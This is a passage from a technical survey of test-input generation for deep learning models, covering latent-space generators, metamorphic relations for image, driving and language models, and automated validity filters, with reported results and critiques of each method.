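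SINVAD's autoencoder doesn't receive a label. Kang and colleagues point out that a decoder given the label 7 tends to produce a clear 7, which makes it hard to generate an image halfway between a 7 and a 9. But without a label, there is no known correct answer to check the model's output against. Human judges also found SINVAD's images more confusing than those from two pixel-level attacks, so many of them may have no correct answer at all. This makes SINVAD better suited to showing which classes a model mixes up than to collecting definite mistakes.

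Kang and colleagues tested that use by planting a fault, as Dunn and colleagues did. They mixed up some of the training labels for pairs of digits that the model rarely confuses, such as 0 and 1, and retrained it. Then they measured how often SINVAD could turn an image of one digit into something the model classed as the other. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the correlation with the amount of mixing was 0.877 for SINVAD's success rate and 0.525 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. On small versions of ImageNet photographs, the correlations were 0.829 and 0.454. Once the mixing reached 20%, the test set error rate correlated with it about as well as SINVAD's success rate did.

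This is better evidence than a count of failures, because the experimenters knew what the fault was. The method would be harder to use on a real model, though. Kang and colleagues could compare each faulty model with a clean one, and they knew which pairs of starting and target classes to examine. A tester who doesn't know has 90 pairs to try for a model with ten classes, and 999,000 for a model with a thousand.

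*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes Mimicry, which changes an image towards the model's second most likely class for it. If a model ranks 5 as the most likely class for an image and 6 as the next, Mimicry mixes in features of a 6.

It also replaces the autoencoder with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. Networks of this kind learn by competition: a generator makes images, and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. StyleGAN's latent point has several layers. In one version, the first three mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Mimicry mixes each layer separately:

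w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g

where w₀ comes from the starting image, w_g comes from an image of the target class, and κ holds a separate weight for each layer. It can therefore give a car the colours of a truck while keeping its shape. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the model is about equally confident in both classes.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and with DeepJanus, which needs a hand-built description of the inputs. On five datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, Mimicry's images were consistently closer to the boundary. Human assessors judged more of its images valid, and its advantage grew as the images became more complex.

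Both SINVAD and Mimicry improve each image through many rounds of search. Duan and colleagues skip the search in their 2026 tool, LATTE. It encodes a starting image and an image from another class, called an anchor, then moves three-tenths of the way from the starting image's encoding to the anchor's. The generator replaces the result with the closest match from a learned set of codes, which helps keep it near the data manifold, and decodes that match into a test image. One starting image can have many anchors, so LATTE can change it in many directions.

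LATTE, Mimicry and SINVAD each started from 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier ResNet50 got right, and each had the same budget. LATTE changed the classifier's prediction 6,284 times, Mimicry 5,429 times and SINVAD 815 times. LATTE took 51 seconds, Mimicry 198 and SINVAD 72. LATTE changed the prediction at least once for every photograph, while SINVAD did so for 42%. LATTE's images also stayed the closest to their starting photographs, as measured by a separate vision network.

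However, nobody checked whether the changed predictions were wrong. Moving an image towards another class is meant to bring it closer to that class, so a changed prediction may be correct. Duan and colleagues found that moving further changed more predictions but also caused more drift from the original. Encoding and decoding an image can also change its prediction without any movement. When Kang and colleagues passed ImageNet test images through their best autoencoder, a ten-class model's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.5%, and with a simpler autoencoder it fell to 32.6%. Duan and colleagues tried moving between one-tenth and half of the way to the anchor but didn't report a control with no movement, so their counts may include changes caused by the generator alone.

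### Covering combinations of features

Searching near boundaries finds failures quickly but leaves large parts of latent space unexamined. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) measure how much of that space a set of tests covers. They first use an out-of-distribution detector to discard inputs that don't resemble the training data. They then encode the remaining inputs, divide each latent dimension into intervals of equal probability, and count how many combinations of intervals the tests include. In a dataset of simple shapes, five of the six latent dimensions corresponded roughly to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth encoded nothing, so the measure could ignore it.

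Dola and colleagues report that test sets with higher coverage tended to contain more inputs that exposed failures. They also found that their measure was more sensitive to differences between test sets than older measures, which are based on the activity of individual neurons.

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure to generate tests. It applies combinatorial interaction testing, an established technique for ordinary software with too many settings to test in every combination. The technique looks for a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two or three settings. For example, if slant and thickness each have 10 intervals, 10 tests are enough to include every slant and every thickness at least once, but including every pairing takes 100.

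The savings are larger when there are more dimensions. In one MNIST example, the latent space has 9 dimensions with 20 intervals each, which makes 512 billion full combinations. There are 84 ways to choose three dimensions, each with 8,000 combinations of intervals, which makes 672,000 three-way combinations. A single test covers 84 of these, one for each choice of dimensions, so in principle as few as 8,000 tests could cover them all. Testing only three-way combinations relies on the assumption that most failures depend on a few features at a time. The tests could still miss a failure that needs five particular features together.

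CIT4DNN can also concentrate on rare inputs. As with high-dimensional bell curves, most points in the latent space lie in a shell at a typical distance from the centre, and the tool can restrict its tests to points unusually near or far from the centre. In the MNIST example, it used a region that only about 1 in 10,000 random samples would reach, so a tester relying on random sampling would have to discard nearly all of them.

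CIT4DNN covered 9 times as many combinations as SINVAD, detected 6.5 times as many faults, and ran 90 times faster. When generating rare inputs, it had 107 times SINVAD's coverage and detected 111 times as many faults. It also covered rare inputs better than random sampling did, using about a millionth as many images. But SINVAD was not designed to generate rare inputs, and a "fault" here is only an input on which two models disagree.

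*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) points out that rare inputs aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. Duan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They gave each tool 10,000 images to find disagreements between two Fashion-MNIST classifiers. LATTE found 4,726, CIT4DNN 2,696 and SINVAD 676. CIT4DNN is still more useful for learning which kinds of input the tests have left out, because its tests also include unusual combinations within a class, while LATTE's may all fall between familiar classes.

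### Keeping the images realistic

Invalid images waste the time of the people who check them. One way to reduce their number is to pull latent points towards the average before decoding. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this with StyleGAN, using the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average latent point and ψ is between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and as ψ falls, the images become more typical and more alike.

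They generated 25 boundary images at each setting and had two people judge whether each one was a valid example of its class. On MNIST, 11 images were valid without regularisation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. With only 25 images per setting, the difference between ψ = 0.6 and ψ = 0.5 could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10, the number of valid images rose from 13 without regularisation to 17 at ψ = 0.6. Fashion-MNIST had little room to improve, since 23 images were valid without regularisation. The valid images also became less varied. At ψ = 0.6, the average visual difference between pairs of MNIST images fell by about a fifth.

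Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting point, only as far as necessary. On MNIST, this took about 11 starting points per valid failure, compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6 and 46 with no regularisation. The valid images were also more varied than at any fixed setting. On CIFAR-10, however, adjusting ψ for each point took 20 starting points per valid failure, compared with 9 at the fixed setting of 0.6.

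Another way to get realistic images is to use a more powerful generator. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weißl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which uses a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a smaller network that adjusts the steps. For each test, HyNeA generates an image, runs the model under test on it, and trains the attached network to keep the pixels close to those of the first image while moving the tested model's answer to a chosen wrong class. This training requires gradients from the model under test, so HyNeA can't test a model whose internals are secret. SINVAD, Mimicry, CIT4DNN and LATTE need only the tested model's outputs.

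Weißl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes, including goldfish, hens and pizza. Every HyNeA image caused a misclassification, after an average of 17 to 25 runs of the classifier. Mimicry succeeded on 82% to 95% of its images and used about 2,500 runs for each. In a small study with 20 usable responses, people judged that the original object was still present in 79% of HyNeA's images and 29% of Mimicry's. For GIFTbench, an earlier tool that adds noise to a diffusion model's latent points, the figure was 46%, based on only two classes. Agreement among the judges was only fair.

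Mimicry scored poorly in the later comparison despite the high validity reported when it was introduced, but the two tests used different objectives. Mimicry's own search stops at the boundary where the two classes are equally likely. The later comparison gave it HyNeA's objectives, which reward going past that boundary to a wrong answer. Because Mimicry mixes in features of the target class, going further can turn the object into something else, and the classifier's new answer may then be right.

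HyNeA also worked on tasks where Mimicry had no suitable target. It changed a classifier's prediction about individual facial attributes, such as glasses or a smile, in every test, while Mimicry almost never did. On street scenes, it disrupted all of an object detector's highest-confidence detections, while GIFTbench disrupted 72%, mostly by degrading the whole image.

Generating realistic photographs this way is slow. HyNeA took about 86 seconds per ImageNet image, averaged over the three classifiers, or roughly 110 seconds for each image that kept its label. If a method succeeds on every image, the failure rate can't distinguish a reliable classifier from an unreliable one. Such a method shows that realistic-looking failures exist near an image, but not how often a user would encounter one.

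### What the generator leaves out

All of these methods depend on what the generator learned. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face dataset with few pictures of people from one ethnic group. An autoencoder trained on it will rarely generate such faces, so SINVAD may have trouble showing that a classifier treats that group unfairly. A classifier trained on the same pictures is also likely to be weak on that group, so the generator may rarely produce the images that are most important to test.

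A generator can also erase unusual features from the images it receives. Kang and colleagues gave an odd-looking 7 to several autoencoders. Those with small latent spaces rebuilt it as a 3, a 4 or a 9, although they rebuilt ordinary digits well. A tester who used one of them to search around that 7 would be testing a different digit. If an autoencoder has learned to leave out the bar through the stem of a 7, even tests that cover its entire latent space won't include a barred 7. CIT4DNN can combine slants and thicknesses that rarely occur together, but it can't recover a feature that the latent space doesn't represent.

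Steps that make images more realistic can make this worse. Byun and colleagues' plausibility score, regularisation and out-of-distribution filters all favour typical images, and they will remove some rare but valid ones. A higher share of valid images may therefore mean that the generator no longer produces difficult ones. Merabishvili and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation carries this risk, and they kept ψ at 0.5 or above to limit it.

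A tester could instead use a generator trained on a larger and more varied dataset than the classifier's. It might produce the missing faces or barred 7s, but some of its images would fall outside the classifier's training distribution, so the tester should not describe them all as interpolated.

A tester can check whether a generator removes features that cause known failures. The tester collects held-out images that the model gets wrong, passes them through the generator's encoder and decoder, and runs the model on the reconstructed images. A classifier with 0.85% error would misclassify about 85 images in a test set of 10,000. If the model gets most of the reconstructions right, and they still show the same digits, the generator has probably smoothed away whatever caused the mistakes. The check only works for features that appear in the held-out data.

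## Generating tests beyond the training data with rules

A generator that has learned to draw 7s without a bar can't draw one with a bar, but a tester can write a rule that adds a short stroke across the stem. The rule also provides the test oracle, since a 7 with a bar is still a 7. Testers have written similar rules for photographs, simulated roads and text. In each case, the hard part is making a change big enough to matter without changing the correct answer.

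### Metamorphic relations

Most of these tests rely on a metamorphic relation, a rule for what should happen to the output when the input changes. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the idea in 1998 to get around the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 4,817, but does know that −4,817 has the same square. If the program gives different results for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong.

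For a program f and two or more inputs, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the input relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the output relation Rₒ should hold between the outputs. For the squaring program, Rᵢ is x₂ = −x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The tester takes an existing input, changes it into a second input so that Rᵢ holds between the two, runs the program on both and reports a violation if Rₒ does not hold.

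Suppose a driving model steers 3 degrees left when given a photograph of a sunny road, and the tester then adds fog to the photograph. Rᵢ requires the second image to show the same road in fog, and Rₒ requires the two steering angles to match. If the model steers 10 degrees right for the foggy image, it violates the relation.

In a text example from Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise described a man playing, and the hypothesis had him performing. GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral", since he might have been playing at home. When they paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that the hypothesis did follow. Rᵢ requires the second text to be a paraphrase of the first, and Rₒ requires the answers to be the same, so this was a violation that could be detected without knowing the right answer.

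Once written, a relation can check any number of tests, but it only detects inconsistency. For example, a squaring program that returned 0 for every number would always pass Terragni's test.

### Fog, rain and steering angles

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to find failures in models that steer a car from camera images. They tested three models, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had placed well in a competition run by the education company Udacity. DeepTest can change an image in nine ways. It brightens the image by adding the same amount to every pixel, and raises the contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. It can also shift, stretch, slant, rotate or blur the image, and add fog or rain with Photoshop filters. It then searches for combinations of these changes, favouring those that activate parts of the network that earlier images had left inactive.

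The obvious relation is that the steering angle should stay the same. But a car can safely steer at slightly different angles on the same stretch of road, so demanding an exact match would cause many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore relaxed the relation to

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ is the model's angle for the changed image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. Because the formula uses the human driver's angle, it works only on labelled images. It could also blame the fog for an error that the model was already making on the clear image. That seems to have been uncommon, because on the original versions of the images that DeepTest flagged, the mean squared error was only 0.035, lower than any of the three models' overall errors.

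A low λ causes false alarms, and a high one hides real errors. The models output steering angles on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, the car's maximum. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so at λ = 5 its angle could differ from the driver's by √(5 × 0.06) × 25, or about 14 degrees, before DeepTest reported anything. The table lists this tolerance at three values of λ, with the total number of failures reported for all three models.

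| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

The simple changes also had to pass a second filter. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues kept only settings at which the model's average error stayed close to its error on the original images (within 0.03, for the counts above). This removes changes that alter the correct answer, but it also removes any that the model handles badly on most images. If extra brightness caused large steering errors on almost every road, the filter would discard that setting and DeepTest would not report those errors.

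At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures, including those from the search for combinations. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand, a process they describe as subjective, and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. They didn't measure how many real errors were missed because of the tolerance, and 14 degrees is more than half of the car's steering range to one side.

The total is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of the failures, about 65%. Rambo's input is the difference between consecutive images, so one weakness in how it handles those differences might explain most of these failures.

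Tian and colleagues then retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images added to its training data. Its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and on rainy ones from 0.13 to 0.07. The changed images therefore contained enough information to steer by, which the original model had not learned to use. But the same filters produced both the training and test images, so the result doesn't show that Epoch would steer better in real fog.

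### Weather learned from video

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather looked fake. Its fog resembled a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain was a set of lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. If the weather is unrealistic, a tester can't tell whether the model or the test caused a failure. Simple filters also can't produce some kinds of weather, such as snow, which changes the road and the trees in different ways.

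DeepRoad learns its weather from examples. It uses a method called UNIT, which trains one encoder and decoder on sunny images and another pair on snowy ones, and makes both pairs share a latent space. To turn a sunny photograph x into a snowy one, DeepRoad encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes it with the snowy decoder:

snowy version of x = G_snow(E_sun(x))

UNIT doesn't need photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. Zhang and colleagues took sunny images from Udacity's driving data and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. The generated images they show look much more natural than DeepTest's, but the team didn't measure realism.

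DeepRoad therefore combines the two kinds of test. A learned generator makes the image, and a metamorphic relation defines what the model should do with it. The images can go beyond the driving model's training data because the snow and rain come from a different source.

DeepRoad compares the model's angle on the changed image with its angle on the original, so it needs no human labels. These are the numbers of images on which the angle changed by more than 10 degrees and by more than 40:

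| Model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are odd, because every angle that changed by more than 10 degrees also changed by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn may be less stable because, unlike Chauffeur, it doesn't use the history of earlier images. They did not test another possible explanation. Autumn steers by the apparent motion between images, and DeepRoad repaints each image separately, so the painted rain could flicker from one image to the next and disrupt that motion. If so, many of the 5,279 failures would come from how the test images were made, not from the rain.

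### Changing pixels and editing curves

DeepTest and DeepRoad start from a condition that a driver would recognise, such as fog. Other tools start from the model and look for whatever small change makes it fail. DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, describe, takes an image that several models place in the same class c and alters it until one model disagrees. With three models, it maximises

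F₁(x)[c] + F₂(x)[c] − λ₁F₃(x)[c] + λ₂n(x)

where F₁(x)[c] is the first model's probability for class c, and n(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The first three terms keep two models at their original answer while pushing the third away from it. The last term steers the search towards unused parts of the networks. DeepXplore uses gradients to decide how to change the pixels, so it needs access to the models' internals.

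Pei and colleagues limit the changes to keep the images plausible. One setting lets DeepXplore only brighten or darken the whole image, another lets it cover a single rectangle, and a third lets it add small black patches that look like dirt on a lens. Across fifteen models, DeepXplore took less than a second on average to find a disagreement between models. In one case, a driving model correctly turned left when given the original photograph but turned right into a guardrail when given a slightly darker version.

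DeepTest also brightens the whole image, but it differs from DeepXplore in how it chooses the amount and how it decides that the model has failed. DeepXplore uses several models as the oracle, which is a particular weakness for extrapolated tests. Its three driving models were all trained on the same Udacity data, so they might all make the same mistake on a scene unlike anything in that data, and DeepXplore would report no disagreement.

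DLFuzz also changes pixels by following gradients, but its objective includes the distance from the starting image. Riccio and Tonella (2020) report in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* that its images were less realistic and less varied than those from their own tool, DeepJanus. DLFuzz works on one stored image at a time, so it can't test whether a car leaves its lane during a drive.

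DeepJanus edits a description of the input instead of its pixels. To change a digit, it traces the image into smooth curves, moves one of the points that control their shape, and turns the curves back into an image. Moving a point can bend or stretch a stroke but can't scatter grey specks across the background. To change a driving test, it moves the points that define the centre line of a road, and a simulator then drives a car along the new road.

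The tool searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. For digits, it scores a pair (a, b) by

e(a) × e(b)

where e is the model's confidence in the correct digit minus its confidence in the strongest rival. The product is negative when the model gets exactly one of the two right. A second score rewards pairs whose members are close together and which differ from the pairs already found, so that the results spread along the whole edge of the region that the model can handle.

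Riccio and Tonella tested this with two driving models. One was trained on a single road shaped like a sine wave, and the other was also trained on 30 more varied roads. DeepJanus made the weaker model leave its lane on many realistic roads. Almost all the roads on which the stronger model failed violated American highway guidelines, which set a minimum bend radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. The experiment is a good test of extrapolation because the weaker model's training data had a known gap. A generator trained only on that model's images would have had examples of only one road shape, while DeepJanus could create any shape that the road's points allowed.

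However, DeepJanus needs someone to build a suitable description of the input. Curves describe digits and roads well, but a photograph of a hen has no equally simple set of points to move.

### Checklists and templates for text

Rules for text developed along similar lines. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and a software tool for testing language models. Testers go through a list of capabilities, such as negation, names and the order of events, and try to write up to three types of test for each:

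- **Minimum functionality test:** a simple input with a known answer. A model that judges sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- **Invariance test:** a change that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline.
- **Directional expectation test:** a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

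The second and third types are metamorphic relations and work on unlabelled text. Tests of the first type often come from templates. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" always gives a negative sentence, so one label covers every combination of words. With 5 negations, 8 verbs and 20 things, it makes 800 tests. Templates also work for school mathematics, where the tester can change the names and numbers in a problem and recalculate the answer. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, consists of problems made this way.

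In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The research model BERT failed on 85% of them, yet it was 91.5% accurate on the held-out film reviews that contained a negation. Switching from films to airlines probably doesn't explain the gap, because BERT made no mistakes on short airline sentences with a clearly positive or negative word, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary." These systems are long out of date, and their failure rates aren't evidence about current models. But the results show that a model can score well on held-out examples containing negation and still fail on a simple form of it.

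Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helped people test models. In a session of about five hours, a Microsoft team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about in a product that they and their customers had already tested heavily. In a second study, 18 people in three groups of six spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. The table gives the average per person.

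| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, but another person who rated the bugs later gave nearly the same totals. Most of the improvement came from the list, so the people without help lacked ideas for tests more than they lacked examples. Templates multiplied the number of examples per test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

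Writing templates by hand is also slow. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AutoTestForge* that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities, and up to two days to write a full set. Their tool uses a language model to write the templates and score their fluency, and keeps only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10. Several other models then vote on whether each sentence generated from the templates has the right label. This saves time, but the label becomes unreliable if the voting models make the same mistake.

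### Thirty-six relations on three language models

Cho and colleagues conducted the largest study of metamorphic relations for language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations for text, and collected 191 distinct relations across 24 tasks. They built a tool, LLMORPH, that implements 36 of these relations, and ran it on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. They used 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, judging sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. Simple code made some of the changes to the inputs, such as adding typos. Hermes 2, which was also one of the models under test, made the more complicated ones, such as paraphrases.

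In 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

Some violations are false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand (the paper gives its size as both 937 and 967) and judged about 62% to be real failures. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that did too much or too little. One rule for adding misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which even a person might not understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. LLMORPH used a similarity score to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, and sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different. When naming relations, a model might call Charles II the "son" of Charles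 I in one answer and the "successor" in the other, and both are right.

The four datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each original input was correct. The approximate shares of all tests in the table add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
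| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The main argument for using both methods is the 11% of all tests in which the model violated a relation but checking its original answer against the label found no error. Some of these violations are false alarms. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to labelled testing, because if a paraphrase keeps the correct answer, a tester who has the label could use it to check the model's answer to the paraphrase too. The relations missed about three-quarters of the wrong answers to the original inputs, usually because the model gave a similar wrong answer to both versions.

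One of the 36 relations leaves the input unchanged. The tester sends the model the same input twice and checks that the answers match. The models violated this relation 10% of the time, so it serves as a control for how often violations occur when the input has not changed. Inserting extra words, which Cho and colleagues list among their best relations, had a violation rate of 17% on the same four tasks, so the added words may account for only about 7 percentage points. Cho and colleagues also reran 99,099 violations nine more times each. Only 28% recurred in every run, while 38% appeared in half of the runs or fewer. The control suggests that randomness matters a good deal when a tester wants to know the effect of a particular change, although Cho and colleagues conclude that it is not a major concern.

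They recommend two other relations for combining a high violation rate with few false alarms. The first swaps two names in a one-way relationship. If the model called the first person the parent of the second, it should answer "child" after the swap. Models violated this relation in 80% of tests, but the original answer had already failed the label check in about as many, so the relation mostly flagged inputs that labelled testing would also have flagged. The second puts the nouns and adjectives of a review in capital letters, and the sentiment should then become stronger. Models violated it in 21% of tests, and in nearly all of those the original answer had been correct. Labels of "positive" and "negative" can't reveal this weakness, although some users may not mind a model that ignores capitals.

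The models violated four relations about logical consistency in 2% of tests or fewer. One of these relations is that if one statement implies a second and the second implies a third, the model should not say that the first contradicts the third.

Terragni suggests that teams write five to ten relations for their own product and track the violation rate each time the model or its instructions change. False alarms do less harm here because a steady rate of them doesn't hide a sudden rise in violations.

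Testers can also combine changes, but the text may soon become unreadable. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) addresses this with a score that multiplies the share of answers a change alters by the changed text's similarity in meaning to the original. In the paper's illustration, light misspelling alters 33% of answers and has a similarity of 0.87, so it scores 0.29. Heavy misspelling alters 68% of answers but has a similarity of only 0.11, so it scores 0.07. By this measure, the most effective changes across tasks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B were synonyms chosen to fit the context and what the paper calls graphical transformations.

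### How far a rule goes

Changing an input by a rule doesn't guarantee that the result lies beyond the training data. A paraphrase of a common question may be closer to the training data than the original was. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for reworded duplicates and showed how often a language model may already have seen the same problem in other words. Even badly damaged text can resemble the training data. While checking results by hand, Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered heavily altered inputs too well, and suspected that the models had been trained on the original datasets. Before calling a test extrapolated, a tester has to measure the changed input against the training data, just as for a generated image.

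Many rules have an adjustable setting, so a tester can add fog, for example, in small steps and note where the images pass the chosen threshold and where the model starts to fail. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives each change a severity from 0 to 5 and tests the changes in combination. The paper points out that a lane-detection model might cope with fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present. If three changes acted independently and the model were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate with each one alone, its accuracy with all three together should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A lower result would mean that the changes make each other worse.

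The number of combinations grows quickly. Three changes with six levels each give 216 tests, and every test runs the model on many inputs. TestifAI tests only single changes and pairs, then trains a second model to predict the results for the rest. On five tasks, its estimates of overall accuracy under three or four changes were within 7 percentage points of the true figure, and it ran the model 60% to 80% fewer times.

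Unlike a generator trained on the same data, a rule can add something that no training example contains. Someone writing a rule for snow can use knowledge or YouTube videos of winter roads that the driving model's training data lacks. Rules can also describe inputs that nobody has collected, such as a road with a bend that no engineer has built.

Testers who use rules find only the kinds of failure they thought to look for. Without a list to prompt them, participants in the CheckList study tested about three capabilities each, and more examples would not have led them to a fourth. Microsoft's team came up with tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, including hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good". A catalogue of 191 relations helps, but it covers only ideas already found in 44 papers.

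## Checking that a failed test is valid and its answer correct

A test tool reports a failure when the model's answer differs from the expected one. Sometimes the model has made a mistake, but the tool may also have produced a meaningless image, or turned a 5 into a 6 and kept 5 as the expected answer. In the second case, a model that correctly answers 6 is reported as failing.

### Three separate questions

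A tester who examines a reported failure has three things to find out:

- **Is the input valid?** In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella, who also built DeepJanus, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for a classifier of animals.
- **Is it realistic?** An edited photograph of a dog may look very unnatural and still clearly show a dog, so it is valid but unrealistic.
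- **Is the expected answer still right?** This is label preservation. If a tool starts from a house number 5 and produces a sharp, natural-looking 1, the image is valid and realistic, but the expected answer is wrong.

How much realism matters depends on the purpose of the test. Riccio and Tonella consider faint, carefully chosen pixel noise more relevant to security than to everyday reliability, because an attacker might add it but a working camera almost never would. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, 2025) score naturalness separately from the number of failures, and warn that simple measures of distance between images often don't reflect what people notice.

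Published validity rates can mix validity with realism. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) describe a company that adds artificial snow to South Korean photographs of power-grid equipment to test its software for Canadian winters. They count one image as invalid because a white-out hides the equipment, and another because the snowflakes make no sense. The first image is invalid in Riccio and Tonella's sense, while the second looks more like a problem of realism.

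Outside image classification, validity can depend on operating conditions. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) tested an autopilot that should bring an aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. The autopilot failed when the nose pointed steeply down and the engine had almost no boost for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook rules out both conditions during a climb, so these failures reveal no fault in the autopilot. Their method infers a rule that describes a group of failing tests, so an expert can judge the rule once instead of judging every test.

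### How two automated filters work

Checking tests by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the validity check. Two filters, DAIV and SelfOracle, each use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the model under test. The autoencoder usually reconstructs images like those it was trained on better than other kinds.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced DAIV, short for Distribution-Aware Input Validation. Its decoder returns a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel instead of a single shade. DAIV encodes an image x, draws L points from the resulting cloud in latent space, decodes each one and averages the probability that the results give to the original image:

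fidelity(x) = [p(x | μ₁, σ₁) + … + p(x | μ_L, σ_L)] / L

It rejects images whose fidelity falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester needs an anomaly dataset, a collection of images of the same size that show something else. For MNIST digits, Dola and colleagues used the clothes in Fashion-MNIST. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

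Here precision can be read as the share of accepted images that are valid, and recall as the share of valid images that the filter accepts. The best threshold scored 0.99 out of 1 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies for SVHN. These scores measure how well DAIV separates digits from images of other objects, such as trousers and lorries. A test generator is more likely to produce a badly distorted digit, which may fall on either side of the threshold.

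SelfOracle, which its developers designed for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly dataset. It measures the reconstruction error e, the difference between an image and its rebuilt version, for every training image. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive quantities, to those errors. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, ε, and SelfOracle finds the threshold t at which the area under the fitted curve g beyond t equals that rate:

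∫ₜ^∞ g(e) de = ε

With ε = 0.01, about 1% of ordinary images would have errors above the threshold, and SelfOracle would wrongly reject them.

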